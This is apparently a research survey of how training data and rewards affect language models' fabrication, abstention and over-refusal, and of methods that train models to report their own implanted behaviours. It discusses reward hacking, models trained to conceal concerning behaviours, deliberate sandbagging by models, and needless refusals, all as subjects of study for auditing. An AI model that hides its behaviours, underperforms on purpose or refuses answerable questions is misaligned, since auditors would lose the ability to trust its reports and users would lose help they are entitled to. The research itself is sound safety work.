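A lenient checker has the opposite effect. Kalai and colleagues warn that language models used as graders sometimes accept wrong guesses. If a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and makes no other mistakes, a 50% threshold effectively becomes about 44%. Liang and colleagues chose a strict judge for training to reduce reward hacking, in which a model learns to satisfy the judge without doing the task. They acknowledge that a language model judge may be biased and may reject valid explanations.

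Rewards are noisy even with a perfect checker because each group of sampled answers is small. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on a question, and a group contains seven answers and one abstention. In 29% of such groups, most of the answers will be wrong, so that training step will encourage the model to abstain on a question it should answer. These errors tend to cancel out over many groups, but less so when the training set is small.

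### Choosing a threshold

Someone has to decide how much a wrong answer costs, and the best model depends on that decision. The table applies three costs to the results for Llama with documents, in points per hundred questions:

| Cost of a wrong answer | Threshold | RL, two-valued reward | TruthRL | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17% | 42.7 | 40.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 4.5 | 25.6 | 0 |
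| 3 | 75% | −90.9 | −12.0 | 0 |

TruthRL does best at the threshold it was designed for. If the penalty for wrong answers is low, a model that always guesses does slightly better, and if it is high, both models do worse than one that never answers. Training with a penalty of 3 would presumably have made Llama abstain more, but might also have made it too cautious for someone who only wants ideas to check.

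Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the threshold in the prompt so that one model can serve all of these users. A well-behaved model would answer fewer questions as the stated threshold rises, and a tester could check this by comparing its accuracy and error rates across thresholds. The proposal is for evaluation, but a developer could also vary the stated threshold and the matching penalty during RL. RLCR doesn't require choosing a threshold during training, because the user can apply one to the model's stated confidence afterwards.

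Changing a penalty can also have effects that the arithmetic doesn't predict. When Liang and colleagues strengthened the penalty for needless abstention from −0.5 to −1, needless abstentions fell from 22.8% to 20.4%, as expected. But abstentions on unanswerable questions rose from 63.9% to 68.1%, although the stronger penalty should have made the model more reluctant to abstain. Designers therefore have to test several values and measure the effect on both answerable and unanswerable questions.

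## Does more training data reduce fabrication?

More training data reduces some fabricated claims and increases others, depending on what is added. Adding a small share of questions answered with "I don't know" can restore most of the abstention that ordinary reinforcement learning removes, but a share of about half lowers accuracy. Training on more facts the model doesn't know lowers its accuracy on other facts. Repeated passes over the data help the model recall the facts it contains, but eventually make the model worse on facts outside the data.

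### Four meanings of "more data"

Suppose a designer has 10,000 training questions. The target answer to 1,000 of them is "I don't know", and those 1,000 all ask where obscure people were born. The designer could add to this in four ways:

| Change | Examples | Share of abstentions | Kinds of question with abstentions | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 10% | 1 | 2 |
| More examples of the same sort | 20,000 | 10% | 1 | 2 |
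| More abstentions in place of ordinary answers | 10,000 | 30% | 1 | 2 |
| More variety among the abstentions | 10,000 | 10% | 4 | 2 |
| More passes | 10,000 | 10% | 1 | 4 |

Doubling the examples and doubling the passes over the data both double the number of weight updates. An experiment that only adds examples therefore can't show whether the new content or the longer training caused the result.

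### More examples

Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models for one pass on sets of 60 to 1,920 facts, and then on every fact in a category. They report that accuracy peaked at 240 facts and that models trained on 1,920 did up to 14% worse. But the 14% drop compares training on 240 half-known facts with training on 1,920 facts the model had never completed correctly, so it mixes the effects of quantity and category.

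Their detailed results for Llama 3 8B separate the two. The last two columns show accuracy after the researchers restored the original values of the 10% of weights that had changed most, which undid about 87% of the total change.

| Correct completions before training | 240 facts | 1,920 facts | 240 facts, weights reset | 1,920 facts, weights reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 45.0 | 58.3 | 52.1 |
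| Up to 25% | 58.0 | 52.4 | 59.5 | 57.1 |
| 25–50% | 59.3 | 58.8 | 60.4 | 61.7 |
| 50–75% | 59.1 | 57.7 | 59.8 | 60.0 |
| Over 75% | 54.0 | 55.2 | 54.7 | 58.2 |

Adding facts that were new to the model lowered its score by 10 points, while adding facts it could usually recall lowered the score little or not at all. After the reset, the larger set gave better results in the three best-known categories. The model had evidently learned something useful from the extra examples, but training had also made many changes that only disrupted its existing knowledge.

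With eight examples per update, one pass over 240 facts takes 30 updates, and one pass over 1,920 takes 240. Training for eight passes over the smaller set would match the number of updates and show how much of the drop comes from longer training. The results on invented towns have the same limitation. Kaplan and colleagues' models forgot more as the number of new facts rose to a million, but with more facts, the models also trained for longer.

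### More passes over the same facts

In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) controlled which facts were in the training data by training models from scratch on Google's Knowledge Graph. This database stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as an album, "has track" and a song title. The models had 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters, and each fact appeared once per pass through the data, with no paraphrases. Given a subject and relation, the model had to supply the object. An answer counted as fabricated if it matched no object in the training data for that pair.

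Researchers compared training on about 6.5 million facts with training on ten times as many. With either set, larger models and more passes through the data generally led to fewer fabricated answers about the training facts. But when model size and the number of passes stayed the same, the larger set led to more fabricated answers, even though training on it involved ten times as many updates. The models had to memorise more unrelated facts with the same capacity.

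Models needed at least 20 passes over the training data to get close to their lowest error rate. Even then, the largest and longest-trained model fabricated about 5% of its answers about facts in the smaller set. Always choosing the most probable token lowered this to about 1.5%, but the model then named fewer of the correct objects for the many subjects that have several, such as a paper with more than one author.

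On facts absent from training, every model fabricated at least half of its answers. This rate fell with more passes over the training data, then rose in the longest runs. Repetition therefore improved the models' recall of the training facts but made their educated guesses about other facts worse.

Hron and colleagues also report that fabrications by larger models are harder for a trained detector to find. But they measured this by the area under the precision–recall curve, which tends to fall as errors become rarer. A detector that guesses at random scores about 50% when half the answers are wrong and about 5% when 5% are. Some of the apparent difficulty may therefore come from the larger models' lower error rates.

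The numbers from Hron and colleagues don't apply to fine-tuning. A model being fine-tuned already knows many facts. Ordinary text also repeats facts in different wordings, which the researchers think is why larger datasets usually help. In addition, their models couldn't decline to answer.

The tradeoff seems to carry over. In the experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, accuracy on other facts also peaked early and fell with further passes. The supervised stage of *Abstain-R1* ran for ten passes, but the third pass produced the best version. Designers need repetition if they want the model to learn the facts in the data, but should stop early if they only want to teach a task.

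### How ordinary reinforcement learning removes abstention

The best-studied quantity for abstention is the share of training questions that have no answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) first tested a share of zero by training four models with RL on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, all answerable. Every model abstained less on unanswerable questions afterwards. For example, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct's abstention rate on one set of unanswerable problems fell from 30% to 8%. Some rates fell by more than 80% of their original value.

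*AbstentionBench* reports a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B trained with Tülu, a published training recipe. Supervised and preference training brought most of the gains in abstention, and the final RL stage reversed some of them. Unlike these training stages, increasing model size from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had little effect on abstention in Llama 3.1.

To restore abstention, Song and colleagues made a dataset called Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM). They had OpenAI's o3-mini edit each problem in one of five ways: delete a necessary fact, make one vague, add an impossible condition, ask about something the problem never mentions, or remove the question. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting at 1 on a blackboard and erases one, leaving an average of 35 7/17. The erased number is 7. The edited version omits "starting at 1", so several answers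 are possible. Given this version, a model trained with ordinary RL assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37, while a model trained with SUM problems answered "I don't know".

Two of the researchers checked a sample of the edits and judged 87% of those made by o3-mini to be correct. If that rate holds for the whole dataset, a training set with 4,000 SUM problems contains about 500 flawed ones, some of which may still have an answer.

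Song and colleagues then replaced 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, keeping the total number fixed. The model received a reward of 1 for correctly answering an answerable problem or for saying "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. The table compares ordinary RL with the 10% mix. The first three rows give the percentage of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, and the last gives average accuracy on five tests of answerable problems.

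| Test | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUM problems | 1 → 73 | 2 → 90 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 75 |
| Other unanswerable mathematics | 1 → 81 | 8 → 85 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 79 |
| Unanswerable factual questions | 1 → 94 | 9 → 99 | 16 → 35 | 1 → 70 |
| Accuracy on answerable mathematics | 52.8 → 50.0 | 53.4 → 49.8 | 49.4 → 47.2 | 33.8 → 31.8 |

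Three of the models regained the ability to abstain but lost 2 to 4 points of accuracy. The largest losses, of up to 10 points, were on a test with only 40 problems.

### Where a larger share stops helping

The 1% mix had almost no effect. Qwen 2.5 7B abstained on about 80% of unanswerable questions at 10%, and on about 95% at both 30% and 50%. The small mathematics model needed a 30% share before it abstained reliably. Under this reward, a model learns little from an unanswerable problem unless it abstains in at least one of its sampled answers, because otherwise they all score 0. A model that almost never abstains may therefore need many such problems before it learns from any.

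Accuracy fell most at the 50% share, from about 55% to 45% for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, however, stayed between 50% and 53% at every share.

The reward helps explain this. Let u be the probability that a problem has no answer, and q the model's chance of solving it if it does. Answering earns (1 − u)q on average, and "I don't know" earns u. Abstaining therefore pays whenever

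q < u ÷ (1 − u)

If the model can't tell faulty problems from sound ones, u is simply the share of unanswerable problems in the training data. Such a model should abstain when its chance of solving a problem is below these thresholds:

| Unanswerable share | Abstain if the chance of success is below |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 100% |

When half the problems are unanswerable, a model that can't spot the faulty ones should never answer, but one that learns to spot them will have a low u for sound problems and can keep answering those. The share of unanswerable problems therefore acts like the penalty for a wrong answer in Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, even though this reward has no such penalty.

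Another possible cause is that the models had less practice solving answerable problems, because replacing half of the problems removed 20,000 answerable ones. Training on only the remaining answerable problems would show how much this matters.

### Does the abstention transfer to facts?

Song and colleagues interpret the high abstention rates on factual questions as evidence that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. The test can't show this because it contains only unanswerable questions, such as where all aliens are located, and so can't detect over-refusal. All of their tests with answerable questions used mathematical or scientific problems. The training data also contained no sound question that the reward treated as beyond the model's knowledge. Answering "I don't know" to a question about the location of Benedict would earn 0, the same as a wrong guess.

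The prompts may also have increased abstention, because each question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned models often choose an "Unknown" option simply because the prompt offers one, including on 34.5% of answerable items in one test. The models trained on SUM may abstain less when a user doesn't suggest it.

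*DeclineCraft* (2026) later tested Abstain-R1, whose RL stage used the SUM problems, on both answerable and unanswerable questions with retrieved documents. The model abstained on 87.7% of unanswerable questions but attempted only 73.1% of answerable ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on the same share of unanswerable questions but attempted 78.7% of answerable ones. Two other models fine-tuned to abstain, both called Trust-Align, abstained on slightly more of the unanswerable questions but attempted only about 43% of answerable ones. *DeclineCraft* concludes that fine-tuning moves models along the tradeoff between answering and abstaining without improving it.

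### The same share with different results

In *FinRAG-12B*, Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026) ran a finer sweep for a banking assistant that answers from documents, varying the share of unanswerable examples from 10% to 30% in two-point steps. They report that 22% worked best and that beyond 26% the model refused too many answerable questions, but they don't publish the scores for each step.

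The final dataset has 17,795 unanswerable examples out of 98,648, which is 18%. The 22% figure matches the ratio of unanswerable examples to all the others. Anyone copying the recipe should check whether 22% means a share of the whole dataset or this ratio.

The order of the data had a much larger effect than changing the share of unanswerable examples by a few percentage points. When Katerenchuk and colleagues trained a model on all the data at once, it refused 46.5% of the 258 test questions, and only 39% of those refusals were correct. In their two-stage version, the model first learned to answer from documents, then trained on a second set in which almost half of the examples were unanswerable. It refused 13.2% of the questions, and 56% of those refusals were correct, so about 15 of its 34 refusals were mistakes. The share of unanswerable examples in the whole dataset therefore doesn't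 determine how often the model will refuse.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) offers weaker evidence about supervised training before RL. With R-Tuning labels, most of the training answers for the small models were "I don't know", and accuracy collapsed. Another version replaced a random 30% of the answers with abstentions. The researchers suspect that 10–20% would work better but didn't test that range.

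### Deleting, upweighting or rewriting examples

A designer can also leave the size of the dataset alone and change the examples that most affect abstention. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this on 64,000 examples of ordinary instruction data, with one pass and the same order in every run. To find the examples, they used influence functions, which estimate how giving an example slightly more weight would change a chosen behaviour. The score for an example z is

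I(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

Here f is the average log-probability of abstention answers to 300 unanswerable questions, L(z) is the training loss on example z, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. H is the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, so H⁻¹ adjusts for the loss curving more in some directions than in others. A positive score is a prediction that giving z more weight in training will increase abstention.

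In one high-scoring example, the user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the target answer is a refusal. In a low-scoring example, the user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the target answer is a confident comparison.

For each of four models, they took the 1,600 highest-scoring or 1,600 lowest-scoring examples, 2.5% of the data, and retrained after making one change:

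- Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had small, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the opposite direction from the prediction. Other weights didn't help.
- Replacing their answers with one of 80 stock abstentions consistently increased abstention.
- Replacing their answers with statements of willingness to help consistently reduced it.

The table shows the effect of adding abstentions to whichever group worked better for each model. Recall is the percentage of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, and precision is the percentage of its abstentions that were justified.

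| Model | Recall, original data | Recall, random examples rewritten | Recall, selected examples rewritten | Precision, original data | Precision, selected examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 49.0 | 66.3 | 61.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 63.2 | 74.6 | 63.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 72.5 | 66.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 63.3 | 77.0 | 67.7 |

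Rewriting the same number of random examples raised recall by at most 5.5 points, compared with 14 to 21 points for the selected examples. The choice of questions to pair with abstentions therefore mattered more than the number of abstentions, as Kang and colleagues also found. Deletion probably did little because the remaining 62,400 examples still taught the model to answer, while rewriting added examples of abstaining.

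The number of rewritten examples also mattered. Among sets of 800, 1,600 and 3,200, the largest (5% of the data) generally had the strongest effect, so the effect had not clearly levelled off at that size. Deleting or upweighting more examples brought no consistent gain.

The models also abstained needlessly more often, which recall does not measure. Recall and precision together imply roughly one more needless abstention for each additional justified one, with the ratio ranging from 0.8 to 1.3 across the four models. OLMo 2 7B's overall accuracy was 70.1% before training and 70.0% after. As with the models in *DeclineCraft*, training made these models more likely to abstain but not clearly better at choosing when to do so.

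Some of those abstentions may have been counted as needless only because of labeling errors in the test, which came from *AbstentionBench*. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) describes an audit that found several of the benchmark's labels hard to defend, and argues that such label noise makes training methods look more alike than they are.

Influence scores take a lot of compute for large models, but a small model's scores may be enough. When Luo and colleagues used the ranking from OLMo 2 1B to choose examples for the other three models, rewriting those examples still generally worked much better than rewriting random ones.

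### More kinds of question

The evidence on variety is the weakest, because none of these experiments varied how many kinds of unanswerable question the data covered while holding the number of abstentions fixed. Luo and colleagues came closest. They chose examples using questions that nobody can answer and questions with false premises. Abstention rose most on those two kinds and much less on subjective questions. On questions with missing context, the chosen examples often did worse than random ones.

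The SUM results look more encouraging because training on faulty math problems increased abstention on factual questions. But the test couldn't show whether what the model learned had transferred or the model had just become more likely to refuse any question. Training on HypoTermInstruct helped Gemma handle invented terms from new topics but barely improved the biographies it wrote.

Adding examples may not make up for poorly chosen answers either. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports a related result about safety training. Models refused fewer harmless requests when their safety data contained only explanations of why requests were harmful than when it contained refusal statements, with or without explanations. Increasing the safety data from 256 to 2,048 examples didn't change that ranking.

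## What happens when a model is trained to describe its own learned behaviour?

A model trained to describe its own learned behaviour names that behaviour correctly far more often than a model without this training. The trained model also tends to claim behaviours it doesn't have. Most experiments on the training data counted only correct descriptions, so they don't show which data would reduce the false ones.

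### Why false self-reports are hard to catch

People who fine-tune a model don't always know what it has learned. For example, a model trained to sound reassuring might have learned to downplay fire risks. The quickest way to find out is to ask the model, and an auditor (someone who checks models for unwanted behaviour) may then act on its answer.

If a model wrongly places Benedict in Louisiana, anyone can look up the correct location, but no reference work describes how a newly fine-tuned model behaves, so an auditor has to test for the behaviour the model reports. Even a long test may be inconclusive, because a behaviour that depends on a rare phrase in the prompt won't appear in thousands of ordinary replies. An auditor who believes a false report may spend days searching for a behaviour that doesn't exist, or hold back a harmless model, while missing a real problem.

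Researchers can get reliable training labels by implanting the behaviours themselves. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained 4,760 small LoRA adapters for one model. Each made the model bring up a topic, such as American basketball, whenever the prompt began with a secret code. They then used 4,660 of these adapters and trained one more so that, when it was combined with any of them, the model would answer the question "What topic were you trained on?"

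On the other 100 models, answers given with the adapter scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic, compared with 1.21 for guesses based on the models' answers without it. Scores rose steadily with the amount of training data. The method is called diff interpretation tuning because the adapter learns to describe the difference between the original and fine-tuned weights.

Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter on 8,760 models that had each learned about one news event, and the adapter could state the headline behind the stories. But an adapter trained on thousands of examples for topics was essentially useless for headlines, and vice versa.

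### Training an introspection adapter

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended this method to larger models and more varied behaviours, and added a DPO stage. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Fine-tune many copies of one model, each on demonstrations of a known behaviour. The full set has 682 copies in eight categories, which include harmless quirks, harmful advice and rules of thumb such as always choosing the cheapest home.
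2. Write a first-person description of each behaviour, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead".
3. Train a single LoRA adapter, the introspection adapter, to make every copy give its own description when asked about its behaviour.
4. Add this adapter to copies left out of step 3, sample their answers, and have another model score each answer from 1 to 10 against the true description.
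5. Continue training with DPO on pairs of accurate and inaccurate answers.

In step 3, the loss is the average over copies i and questions of

−log p(description | question; θ₀ + behaviourᵢ + introspection)

where θ₀ is the original weights and only the introspection adapter changes. The copies get similar questions but need different answers, so the adapter can't succeed by learning one answer. It has to use whatever the behaviour adapter has changed. Prereq-Tune relies on the same principle when it pairs one prompt about Avery Linwood with different knowledge adapters.

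The scoring in step 4 determines what DPO can teach. For a copy that gives very long replies, "I have issues with response length" scores 8 and "I sometimes communicate poorly" scores 4. A claim about an unrelated behaviour scores 1 or 2. The preferred answer in a pair must score at least 7, and the rejected answer must score at least 2 points lower. The researchers also add the true description with a score of 10 and descriptions of unrelated behaviours with a score of 1.

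Vague and false answers both fall short of the 7 that a preferred answer needs, so no pair can favour a vague answer over a false one. "I have no unusual behaviours" can't be a preferred answer either, because every copy in the set has a behaviour to report. The adapter learns that an accurate report is better than a false one, but not that saying nothing is better than making up a report.

### How the training data affects correct reports

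Shenoy and colleagues mostly measured the verbalisation rate, the share of answers to a fixed set of questions that correctly describe the implanted behaviour. They tested the adapters on new behaviours from the training categories and on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to conceal their concerning behaviours. The table shows the main experiments on the data.

| Change to the training data | Model | Effect on correct reports |
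|---|---|---|
| From one category to seven | Qwen3-14B | New behaviours: 20.5% to 64.4% |
| From one category to five | Qwen3-14B | AuditBench: 1.9% to 10.0%, with no further gain at seven |
| 40% of the behaviours in each category | Llama 3.3 70B | New behaviours: most of the performance kept; AuditBench: all of it kept |
| From 100 training samples to 12 | Qwen3-14B | Average of both kinds of test: 6% lower |
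| Benign category added | Llama 3.3 70B | Misalignment behaviours in AuditBench: 40.5% to 25.6% |

Variety seems to matter more than quantity. Adding categories also adds fine-tuned copies, but Llama did about as well with 40% of the behaviours, or roughly 270 copies, as with all of them. For one, three and five categories, the researchers also averaged results across seven adapters trained on different combinations, so a lucky choice of category can't explain the improvement from adding categories. Some of the improvement may still come from coverage, because if the test always included all seven categories, an adapter trained on one would be tested mostly on kinds of behaviour it hadn't seen in training.

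Variety in the training data gave limited help on AuditBench, whose models are unlike those in the training set. Even with seven categories, the Qwen adapter failed to describe the concealed behaviour in about nine in ten answers. With Llama, Shenoy and colleagues found no consistent gain beyond six categories. They consider model size the most important of their changes to the earlier method. With five categories, correct reports on new behaviours rose from 37.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for one with 14 billion.

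The copies in the benign category have helpful roles, such as a medical expert who emphasises safety. Shenoy and colleagues think that so many harmless examples discouraged the adapter from reporting harmful behaviour. They suggest using more categories with fewer copies each, or mixing harmful and harmless behaviours within a category. The evidence is thin because they trained eight adapters, each without a different one of the eight categories, so only one lacked the benign data. They also note that some of the differences come from ordinary variation between runs.

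In some audits, it could be worth losing some correct reports of harm if the benign examples also made the adapter less likely to report harm in harmless models. AuditBench has no harmless models, so the experiment couldn't test this.

A similar problem affects an experiment on faulty labels. Some copies never showed the behaviour they were meant to learn, so their descriptions were effectively false. Shenoy and colleagues trained three adapters with and without such copies from one category, found no clear difference in correct reports, and so left the copies in. But training a model to claim a behaviour it doesn't show could increase false claims without reducing correct ones.

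### Yes/no questions about absent behaviours

One experiment did train the adapter to deny things. The data for each copy contained 100 open questions about its behaviour, 50 questions about how it would respond to a particular prompt, and 50 yes/no questions. About half of the yes/no questions asked whether the copy had a specific behaviour, and others asked about general habits, such as whether it often made irrelevant remarks.

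The adapter could then judge with over 90% accuracy whether a given behaviour was its own. An auditor could check an open report by asking the model whether it has the behaviour it just described. However, every copy in the experiment had some implanted behaviour, so the adapter learned to say no to particular behaviours but had no examples in which the right answer to every question was no.

The accuracy figure also counts denying a real behaviour and accepting an absent one as the same kind of mistake, though only accepting an absent one is a fabricated claim. Accuracy can also understate how well a model distinguishes true cases from false ones. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that a related kind of model often answered "No" whatever the question. On one test it was right only 50% of the time, but the relative probabilities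 it gave "Yes" and "No" ranked a positive case above a negative one 83% of the time.

### Correct reports can rise along with false ones

In a post about their work, Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalisation rate measures only true positives. The rate can therefore rise even as false reports become more common. Suppose one adapter produces 20 correct reports in 100 answers, along with 10 false ones and 70 harmless generalities such as "I try to be helpful", while another produces 64 correct reports and 36 false ones. The second produces more than three times as many correct reports, but also more than three times as many false ones.

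Whole-audit scoring is lenient in the same way. With an introspection adapter, an automated investigator identified the hidden behaviour of AuditBench models 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best method. The investigator made ten predictions per model, and the audit counted as a success if any was right, so a successful audit could include nine false predictions.

In another test, a program grouped a model's answers and listed the five most likely behaviours. In one successful list, the second prediction was correct, but the first was that the model played down medical emergencies, which Shenoy and colleagues describe as a common hallucination of the adapter. The program was meant to keep behaviours that recurred across many answers, but this filter doesn't remove a false claim that the adapter makes repeatedly.

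The researchers did count false reports for one kind of claim. They applied an adapter to two models that a UK AI Security Institute team had trained to sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Some form of sandbagging was described in 33.0% of these models' answers, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models, which don't sandbag. If one in ten audited models sandbagged and these rates applied, 1,000 answers would include about 33 claims of sandbagging from sandbagging models and 142 from the others, so 19% of the claims would come from models that sandbag. Many of those would also be wrong in detail, because the adapter usually named topics and passwords like those in its training data.

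False claims are especially common when researchers add the adapter to the original model, which has no implanted behaviour. Many of its reports then describe behaviours from the training set. Shenoy and colleagues claim in the abstract of the conference version that the adapter also produces faithful introspection in the original model. Their evidence is that an original model that already had one of two concealed behaviours reported that behaviour in 8% to 10% of its answers. This shows some ability to report existing behaviour, but not that most reports about the original model are true.

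Kang and colleagues' blind-guess account predicts these false claims. Every open question in the training data had an answer that described a behaviour, so an adapter that detects nothing unusual will still tend to describe one.

DPO may reduce the problem. It increased correct reports in every case tested, most of all on AuditBench and on copies with several distracting behaviours. Shenoy and colleagues hypothesise that DPO suppresses false reports, but note that it may instead help simply by replacing some unhelpful supervised training. Counting false reports before and after DPO, on models with no implanted behaviour, would distinguish these explanations. The researchers leave improvements to DPO, calibration and abstention to future work.

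As in refusal training, the data could also include ordinary fine-tuned copies of the model, paired with answers such as "I'm not aware of any unusual behaviour". Results on unanswerable mathematics problems suggest that the share of these examples would need testing, because too many could teach the adapter to deny behaviours it could have reported.

### A later count of wrong self-reports

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) measured the false reports directly. They applied the released introspection adapter for Qwen3-14B to seven models with different hidden behaviours and one control with none, and collected 500 answers from each. A language model checked whether each answer described the right behaviour and sorted the wrong ones into false claims about a distinctive behaviour, claims close to the right one, ordinary statements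 that any chatbot might make, answers that performed the behaviour instead of describing it, and incoherent text.

False claims about a distinctive behaviour made up 59% of all answers. The adapter's accuracy also varied between behaviours. For a model that inserted French phrases into English replies, the adapter gave at least one correct answer in five attempts at every question. It gave no correct answers for a model that switched entirely to French, and at least 99% of its answers were false claims. The result was almost the same for a model that phrased its replies as requests for cooperation. So when the adapter couldn't identify the behaviour, it made false claims rather than giving vague answers.

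The introspection adapter made the control model describe itself less accurately. This model was trained on 3,300 ordinary instructions with human-written answers, which only encouraged a tendency to answer thoroughly. Without an adapter, it mentioned this tendency in at least one answer to 55% of the questions. With the introspection adapter, this fell to 36%, and most of its other answers described quirks it didn't have.

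How a behaviour is trained into a model can also affect whether the model reports it correctly. Kutsyk and Zieliński retrained the model that inserts French phrases with a larger LoRA adapter on fewer layers, and the share of questions with a correct report fell from 100% to 10%. Restoring the missing layers didn't help. But for a model that had learned to bring up German nationalism, the same change of recipe raised that share from 0% to 33%. The experiments on behaviour categories don't cover this kind of variation in the training recipe.

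Kutsyk and Zieliński's own method, SAR, trains a separate reporting adapter for each model under audit. It first calculates a behaviour direction v, which is the average hidden state on the model's fine-tuning prompts minus the average on ordinary prompts. While the model practises answering general questions about itself, the loss includes the term

average over layers of max(0, 0.2 − cos(h, v))

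where h is the model's hidden state. If the cosine is 0.05, the penalty is 0.15, and it disappears once the cosine reaches 0.2. This keeps the learned behaviour active while the model describes itself. Two other terms keep the answers fluent and stop the model from, for instance, answering in French when it should be reporting that it does so.

| Method | Questions with at least one correct report | Answers that falsely claim a behaviour |
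|---|---|---|
| Introspection adapter | 39% | 59% |
| SAR | 66% | 29% |

These are averages over all eight models. SAR appears to halve the false claims, but when six people checked a sample of the labels, their judgments implied a reduction by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.7. Both figures for false claims also leave out some fabrications, because an answer that names the right behaviour but invents the circumstances in which it occurs counts as correct. Both methods often produced such answers.

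SAR needs a new adapter for every model and the audited model's fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have. But it can report behaviour that isn't obvious from that data. After training on absurd answers to trivia questions, one model also gave false answers to other questions, and SAR often reported this wider tendency. In another test, SAR reported the switch to French for at most 8% of questions while the model was still learning it, and for over half once the model did it reliably. The fine-tuning data was the same throughout, so SAR wasn't simply describing the data.

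### Describing hidden states instead of behaviour

Activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about the hidden states, or activations, of another model. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, collect hidden states while the target model reads a prompt, then insert them into the oracle along with a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" For an inserted hidden state v, they change the oracle's own state h at a placeholder token to

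h + ‖h‖ × v ÷ ‖v‖

so that the inserted vector has the same length as the one already there. Each oracle starts as a copy of the target's original model, and an auditor can apply it to fine-tuned versions without further training.

The training data has three parts. In one, the oracle answers questions about the target's instructions. In another, it answers yes/no questions about a text. In the last, it predicts the words before or after the point where the researchers collected the hidden states. Karvonen and colleagues compared three mixtures for Qwen3-8B:

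| Mixture | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and yes/no questions | 400,000 | Baseline |
| All three parts, 60% of it word prediction | 400,000 | Better than the baseline on most tests |
| All three parts | 1,000,000 | Best overall |

The first two mixtures are the same size, so the gain between them comes from the content. Shenoy and colleagues did not control for size when they compared one to seven categories. The gain from 400,000 to a million examples could come from either more data or longer training.

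Higher accuracy is better evidence here than in the introspection experiments, because the oracle usually gives an answer, so each extra correct answer tends to replace a wrong one. But the oracle is still often wrong. The oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time when asked for facts about invented people that the target had learned in fine-tuning. When the target concealed a secret word, an oracle found it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined the target's internal states. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle often guesses wrongly because they did not train it to express uncertainty.

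### More specific answers are easier to get wrong

Bauer and colleagues thought part of the original training data encouraged this guessing, because its questions were often about details of a long prompt that the hidden states might not contain. The researchers replaced that data with questions about the target model's own reasoning. Another model split each piece of reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second half that the oracle could plausibly answer from the first half's hidden states, but not easily from its text alone.

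This replacement raised the overall score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, and made the answers more specific. It also seems to have increased fabrication at first, though Bauer and colleagues' description is confusing because it refers to an increase in a score for which higher is better. They explain that a specific claim is easier to identify as false than a vague one. Later changes, such as supplying hidden states from several layers, raised their score for avoiding fabrication from 68.8% to 84.6%. That score also includes tests of whether the oracle can identify the subject of a problem or predict a number, so it measures more than fabrication.

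An oracle trained on vague answers can therefore look more truthful than it is, just as a short biography can have high precision. A fair comparison needs to include both how specific the answers are and how many are false.

DPO worked less well for the oracle than for introspection adapters. Training was unstable, and the oracle often collapsed into a narrow set of answers. Bauer and colleagues couldn't get a language model to reliably distinguish good answers from bad ones, even with detailed instructions. The labels probably explain the difference. Shenoy and colleagues know which behaviour they implanted, so their judge only has to compare two descriptions, but nobody has a reference description of an ordinary hidden state.

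They had better results without any training, by sampling ten answers and keeping one only if at least eight agreed. On the secret-word test, this would change the results for 1,000 questions roughly as follows:

| Method | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 466 | 534 | 0 |
| At least eight of ten agree | 183 | 11 | 806 |

That removes 98% of the wrong answers but also 61% of the correct ones. The check works because this oracle's wrong answers usually vary. An introspection adapter that keeps reporting the same training-set behaviour would pass more often.

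### When the training reward favours unsupported details

Natural language autoencoders, another way to explain hidden states, need no labels for most of their training. One model writes an explanation z of a hidden state h, and a second model tries to reconstruct h from the text alone. Both vectors have length 1, and the first model's reward is

−‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

where ĥ(z) is the reconstruction. If the cosine between the two vectors is 0.8, the reward is −0.4. If one more detail in the explanation raises the cosine to 0.85, the reward rises to −0.3, whether or not the detail is true.

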